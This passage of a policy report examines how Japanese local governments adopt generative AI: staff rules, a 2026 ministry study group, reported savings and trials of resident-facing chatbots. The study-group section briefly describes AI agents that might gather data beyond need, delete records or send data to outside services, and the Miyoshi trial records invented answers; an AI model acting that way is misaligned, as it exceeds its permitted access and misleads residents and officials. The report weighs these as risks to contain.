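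Chiba is the clearest case of the template's influence. Like the template, version 4.0 of its rules requires training, bans entering work information into private apps and includes an incident form. The table of services and permitted classes is Chiba's own. Osaka did not change its staff rules in the month the template came out. Two governments are too few to measure the template's effect, and MIC's next annual survey will be the first that could show it.

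National guidance has been less successful at loosening local rules. The working group observed that fear of leaks tends to limit how local governments use AI, and it wanted MIC to publish worked cases to reassure them. It also reported that residents and assembly members were uneasy about personal data in AI systems, and advised local governments to explain which data they enter and how residents benefit. A mayor who permits class 3B data takes on the work of explaining this as well as the technical work, while a ban needs little explanation.

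### The 2026 study group

MIC opened the study group in July 2026 and expects an interim summary around March 2027. One of its subjects is whether network separation suits AI. At the first meeting, a participant asked whether a closed network and a training opt-out would be enough if AI had access to large amounts of personal data, or whether local governments should run models entirely on their own equipment.

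The second option has drawbacks, according to MIC's slides. An ordinary cloud supplier updates its models continually, while a closed cloud gets updates after some preparation. A local government with its own servers has to buy and maintain the machines and arrange each update itself. Small municipalities would find this the hardest option to afford, and their models could quickly become outdated.

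By the third meeting, on 4 November, the opinions before the group included a broader complaint that local governments had spent several years attaching AI to separated networks and that this was causing strain. It called for the national and local governments to redesign security and networks together with AI in mind. Another suggestion was to connect systems as part of a move to "zero trust", in which the network checks the user and device at every connection. Networks were originally separated to keep one breach from reaching residents' records, and neither proposal removes that reason. MIC also presented a paper on this year's revision of the security guideline, but Nihon Jiji Shimbun found only existing material in the published version.

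Rules on what staff may type into an AI system do not cover the data that AI agents fetch themselves. In its slides, MIC distinguishes agents that follow preset steps, which are easier to test, from agents that plan their own. The latter might collect information that an employee would know to leave alone, delete a record they have permission to edit, or send data to an outside service. Tightening permissions enough to prevent all of this would make an agent much less useful. MIC therefore suggests limiting what an agent may do as well as what it may access.

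Members disagree about who should set those limits. One member thought local governments cannot easily decide an agent's authority alone and need national guidelines. At the first meeting, another had wanted each local government to be able to judge risks for itself, and proposed spreading the organisational structures and procedures for doing so. That may work for Kobe or Osaka, but it is harder to imagine it working in the 737 local governments that had not started on rules for chatbots.

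Human checking is also disputed, since an office that checks every case saves little work. Kyoto Prefecture is testing a compromise in which three AI agents review the same invoice from the standpoints of the spending office, the treasurer and the auditors, and staff concentrate on the points where the results differ. If the agents run on the same model, they may make the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The study group plans to discuss agents in February 2027, a month before the interim summary.

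## What has been gained, what has gone wrong and what remains out of reach?

Local governments report large time savings on writing, coding and data work, but most of the published figures are estimates or forecasts. The best-documented failures come from services that answered residents directly, so no official could catch a wrong answer before residents saw it.

### The savings MIC published

In its 2025 survey, MIC asked local governments what they had gained from generative AI and published five cases. It lists six cities beside them without saying which city belongs to which case. The pairings below are inferred from the population MIC gives for each case, and they leave Suwa, in Nagano Prefecture, without a case.

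| Task | Likely city | Reported effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and emails | Yasu | From 190 hours a month to 51 | Before-and-after figures |
| Draft assembly answers | Hyuga | AI used for up to 96% of more than 150 questions, and less late-night overtime | Share of questions, no hours |
| Planning the city newsletter | Toyokawa | 288 hours a year (47%) | Forecast: 24 hours a month × 12 |
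| Macros, small programs that automate office software | Nisshin | About 4,250 hours in total | Forecast |
| Data analysis | Narashino | 103 hours | Two-month trial |

Yasu's figures are the clearest, but MIC misreported them. The headline on MIC's slide gives the saving as 51 hours a month, which is how long the work still takes. The actual saving is 139 hours a month, or 73%, a little less than one full-time employee's hours.

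More than 1,200 governments answered this part of the survey, and MIC gave priority to cases with many hours saved and a stated percentage, so the five cases are a poor guide to the typical result. None has a control group of similar employees doing the same work without AI. If Yasu had fewer ceremonies to write speeches for in its "after" month, some of the fall in hours was not due to AI.

The forecast for macros is hard to judge because MIC does not say what period it covers. The previous survey reported that a city with the same population, probably also Nisshin, had saved 775 hours on the same task. If that city was Nisshin, the new forecast is more than five times what it had saved by the end of 2024.

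A much stranger figure in the same survey came from a city of 104,000 people, which reported saving 48,333 hours a year on flyers and similar material, a cut of 97%. That means it had been spending almost 50,000 hours a year on them, the full-time work of about 26 employees. MIC published the figure anyway, and the working group on local government AI repeated the 97% in its July 2025 report. MIC dropped image generation from the 2025 cases because no government had reported a sufficient effect.

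The working group also cited a case in which the time spent on meeting minutes had halved, but the survey listed this as a forecast reduction, from 2,800 hours to 1,400.

Saved hours do not necessarily reduce spending. When MIC asked how governments used the time, the most common answers were improving internal procedures (637), spending more time on residents (622) and reviewing existing projects (562). Taking leave or cutting overtime received 440 responses. Some of the governments had not yet adopted AI, so their answers describe intended uses.

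Some gains are hard to measure in hours. The working group heard from one local government that used AI-written code to build its own system for classifying land from satellite images for property tax. A village used AI to write Python code that turned survey results into graphs. Nagaoka City's (長岡市) *職員による生成AIの先行利用について* (2023) reports that employees in the first year of a new post could produce passable work with AI's help. Japanese local governments regularly move staff between departments, so this could matter as much as faster drafting, but nobody seems to have measured it.

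### Uneven use within offices

Office-wide savings depend on how many employees use the tool, and good data on this are scarce. Machida (町田市), a city in western Tokyo, offered a ChatGPT-based assistant to about 200 employees in an early trial. The city's *職員用AIエージェント 試行運用結果報告* records 146 users and 3,640 requests in 14 days, an average of about 25 per user. About 90% of the 135 people who answered a survey said they had used the assistant to some extent. But roughly a quarter of the original group apparently never used it during the 14 days, even though they had been chosen to test it.

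Skill seems to explain part of the difference. Nagaoka noticed in 2023 that employees' general IT ability affected how much they used the model. In a survey by an association promoting digital local government, 133 governments replied in June and July 2026. Of these, 54.9% used generative AI across the whole office, and 82.7% named employees' lack of knowledge as an obstacle, according to DXマガジン's *役所でもAI活用が当たり前に？* (2026). The sample covers only 7% of local governments and may over-represent those interested in the subject. Even so, more than half of respondents called AI and digital reform fairly important but admitted that they had done little about them.

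Training has become more common. In MIC's 2025 survey, training employees overtook making no effort as the most frequent answer.

### Mitoyo's waste-sorting chatbot

Mitoyo, a city of about 59,000 people in Kagawa Prefecture, opened a ChatGPT-based guide to household waste on 1 June 2023, six weeks after Yokosuka's trial began. Residents sort their waste into 18 categories, and collection days differ by district, so people often phone the city with questions. The Matsuo laboratory, an AI research group at the University of Tokyo, built the guide for free. Waste seemed a safe subject because the questions involve almost no personal or confidential information. The city also hoped to help its roughly 1,000 foreign residents, since the model could answer in more than 50 languages.

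The city planned a trial of about six months but stopped it on 7 July. Officials explained why to a visiting committee from Tokyo's Sumida ward, which recorded the conversation in its *行政調査報告書* (2023).

The chatbot's answers were originally about 60% correct. The city had forgotten to warn residents that the service was a trial and that they should not act on the answers, so it had to publish a correction as soon as it found each error. At first, employees stayed until around midnight compiling corrections. After a month of fixes, the answers had improved little and the staff were worn out.

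After closing the tool to the public, the laboratory and the city kept working on it, using about 3,000 examples collected in the trial. By October it was about 90% correct, but the officials wanted close to 100% before a full launch. The city received five to ten calls a day about waste, so an error rate of one in ten would mean a mistake at least every other day. If a resident puts out rubbish on the wrong day, the collectors leave it with a yellow card, and the city has to sort out the problem.

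Some errors were harmless. The chatbot told people to return white food trays to the supermarket, but the city's rule was to put them out with plastic waste. The officials were willing to count such answers as correct.

They also doubted that a better chatbot would save much work. Mitoyo already had a simpler chatbot and a printed guide, and people still phoned. One official said a farmer wondering how to throw away a mower blade would find a phone call quicker. In October 2023 the city was considering a second trial but had not ruled out giving up.

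### Miyoshi's telephone trial

In July 2026 Miyoshi, a city in Hiroshima Prefecture, tried AI for the same task by telephone, with a voice system that answered residents' questions about waste and could transfer callers to an employee. Miyoshi City's (三次市) *ごみ分別案内 Voice AI 実証実験結果報告書* (2026) is much more careful than MIC's savings cases. It counts all 394 calls, assesses a sample of 191 for quality and gives the denominator of each percentage.

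| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Calls outside weekday office hours | 212 of 394 (53.8%) |
| Correct answers, where the city could judge them | 93 of 130 (71.5%) |
| Calls the AI completed without an employee | 79 of 191 (41.4%) |
| Calls with an invented answer | 5 of 175 (2.9%) |

The accuracy figure leaves out 48 calls in which the caller got no help because the system lacked the necessary information. If those calls are included, the system answered 93 of 178 correctly, or 52%.

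The city also calculated a "completion rate" of 74.4%, but warned against reading it as the share of questions resolved. The rate includes 39 calls in which the AI neither answered the question nor transferred the caller but otherwise behaved properly, for example by saying that it could not answer.

Language models improved greatly between the two trials, yet Miyoshi's accuracy was below the 90% that Mitoyo reached in 2023. The comparison is rough, since speech is harder to process than typed text and the cities tested different questions. But many of Miyoshi's problems had causes other than the language model. The system misheard the names of items and districts and stopped talking when a caller murmured agreement. It also lacked information on some kinds of waste, and a newer language model would not add the entries missing from the city's waste list.

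Miyoshi says it cannot tell whether the trial saved staff time, because it has no figures for how long employees previously spent on such calls. It did not survey callers. Demand is also uncertain, since 72 of the calls came on the first day and some people may only have been trying out the service.

Fukuoka City (福岡市, 2026) started with a narrower task, testing an AI phone system in fiscal 2025 that only directed public health centre callers to the right desk. It planned to adopt this system fully from about July 2026. In June it began a separate trial in which AI answers basic questions at any hour, starting with travel passes for older residents. Employees take over difficult questions, but only during office hours. If Fukuoka's callers behave like Miyoshi's, about half will phone outside those hours.

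### Errors from outside, and errors nobody publishes

A city can also be harmed by an AI system it does not run. In October 2025 the generative AI on the social network X produced a news summary that attributed a policy of Nagahama City to Kyoto City. Kyoto's rules for its own employees could not have prevented the mistake, which confused the public and hurt the city's reputation, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation About Kyoto City Spread on X* (2025). X deleted the summary at Kyoto's request and apologised.

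Failures inside local governments are harder to trace. Under MIC's template for staff rules, employees report incidents to their own digital section, but this does not make the incidents public. The failures in Mitoyo and Miyoshi are well documented partly because both ran public trials and discussed the results openly, so these cases may not represent the most common or most serious failures.

### Election offices and the same 90%

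An error rate that is too high for a public chatbot may be acceptable in a tool for staff. Yokohama tested RAG for handling election enquiries between November 2024 and March 2025, with help from the telecoms company NTT East. The project team converted about 4,500 pages of past records, laws and reference books into a form the software could read, then repeatedly adjusted the prompts. An election took place during the trial, which made the test more realistic. NTT東日本's *横浜市の RAG 実証を NTT 東日本が伴走支援し成果を報告* (2025) puts accuracy at about 90% and describes the result as highly practical.

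Mitoyo thought the same percentage was too low for a public service. An election official who knows the rules can catch an odd answer before replying, but a resident asking about a tray usually cannot spot one. Election questions can have higher stakes, though, because someone could lose their vote if the official misses a plausible error about eligibility.

In May and June 2026, election offices in Yokohama and Sendai tested another tool for handling residents' enquiries, developed by NEC and the publisher Gyosei. The developers announced that more than 90% of users found its answers accurate and more than 70% thought it would make work more efficient, according to クラウド Watch's *NECとぎょうせい、自治体選挙事務での市民応対業務を支援する生成AIの実証実験を実施* (2026). Both figures reflect users' opinions, so the first does not show what share of the answers were correct, and users may have missed errors.

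### How Ichinoseki revised its interview tool

Ichinoseki, a city in Iwate Prefecture, developed a tool that suggests questions to an official during a welfare interview. Accuracy was not the main difficulty. The early versions got in the way of the conversation, as a list published by Iwate Prefecture (岩手県) makes clear:

| Version | What it did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| First | Suggested questions in real time, with reasons | The team could not easily prepare and maintain all the reasons, and officials could not see at a glance what to ask |
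| Second | Gave simpler suggestions in real time | It suggested questions officials already meant to ask, kept their eyes on the tablet, and ran up costs by calling the model repeatedly |
| Third | Made suggestions when the official pressed a button | It missed subjects that had not come up, and officials did not know what to ask first |
| Fourth | Separated standard questions from practical know-how | Officials wanted to mark what they had asked and to cross-check with the AI |
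| Final | Let both the AI and the official tick off questions | |

The second version had the most basic flaw, because an official who keeps watching a screen is likely to listen less closely to the person across the table. The third version fixed this but no longer reminded the official of subjects nobody had mentioned, which is one of the main benefits of a prompt. The standard questions in the fourth version partly restored that benefit, but an ordinary checklist could do the same without AI.

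The city found these ordinary design problems by having people try the tool. A town that buys a finished product may discover them only after signing the contract.

### Accuracy, and the cost of checking

MIC asks all local governments, including those without generative AI, to name up to three obstacles to adopting it. The table gives the number of answers for the first two surveys and the ranking for the third.

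| Obstacle | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts about accuracy | 562 | 522 | 1st |
| Lack of people to do the work | 476 | 549 | 2nd |
| Fear of leaking confidential information | 458 | 365 | 3rd |
| Unknown benefits | 495 | 471 | 4th |
| Cost | 351 | 436 | 5th |
| Not knowing which tasks to use it for | 466 | 413 | 6th |

Doubts about accuracy returned to first place in 2025, although the models had improved greatly since 2023. Fear of leaks rose from sixth place to third in the last survey, possibly because governments were considering more sensitive work by then, but the survey did not collect reasons.

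Some governments avoid AI because it makes mistakes. In response, the working group asked for a human check and pointed out that the accuracy needed depends on the purpose. This is sensible for a draft greeting or a list of ideas. Mitoyo's officials accepted that 90% accuracy might be enough for some tasks, but they could not think of many in a city office.

Checking also uses up some of the time AI saves. In a staff survey by Shiga Prefecture (滋賀県), people who did not want to keep using ChatGPT, or were unsure, complained that verifying its answers took time and that specialist questions produced nonsense. Nagaoka's staff found that getting a polished document took a lot of work on the prompt, and suggested asking for a draft worth 50 points out of 100 instead. They had better results with brainstorming, where they felt a 30-minute task might take five minutes. Ideas need little checking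 because the employee can ignore the bad ones.

AI therefore saves the most time when the employee already knows the subject, or when an error would do little harm. An official can check a speech for a local festival in a minute. Checking an unfamiliar point of tax law may take as long as looking it up without AI, and inexperienced employees need the most help with that task. RAG can help an employee find the right passage faster, but the employee still has to understand it.

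The working group warned that employees who rely too much on AI may not develop their own reading, writing and planning skills, and would then be unable to judge its output. It wanted training to cover those skills as well as prompt writing. This would add to the cost of AI, which small municipalities had already told the group was hard to justify.

Decisions about individual residents are a harder problem because Japanese administrative law generally requires an authority to give reasons when it refuses an application. A language model's explanation may be convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Ichinoseki had trouble supplying reasons even for suggested interview questions, which an official was free to ignore. A separate MIC study group has been examining the legal problems that AI raises under general administrative law. Meanwhile, an official who uses AI to prepare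 a decision on public assistance still needs to know the case well enough to explain a refusal to the applicant.
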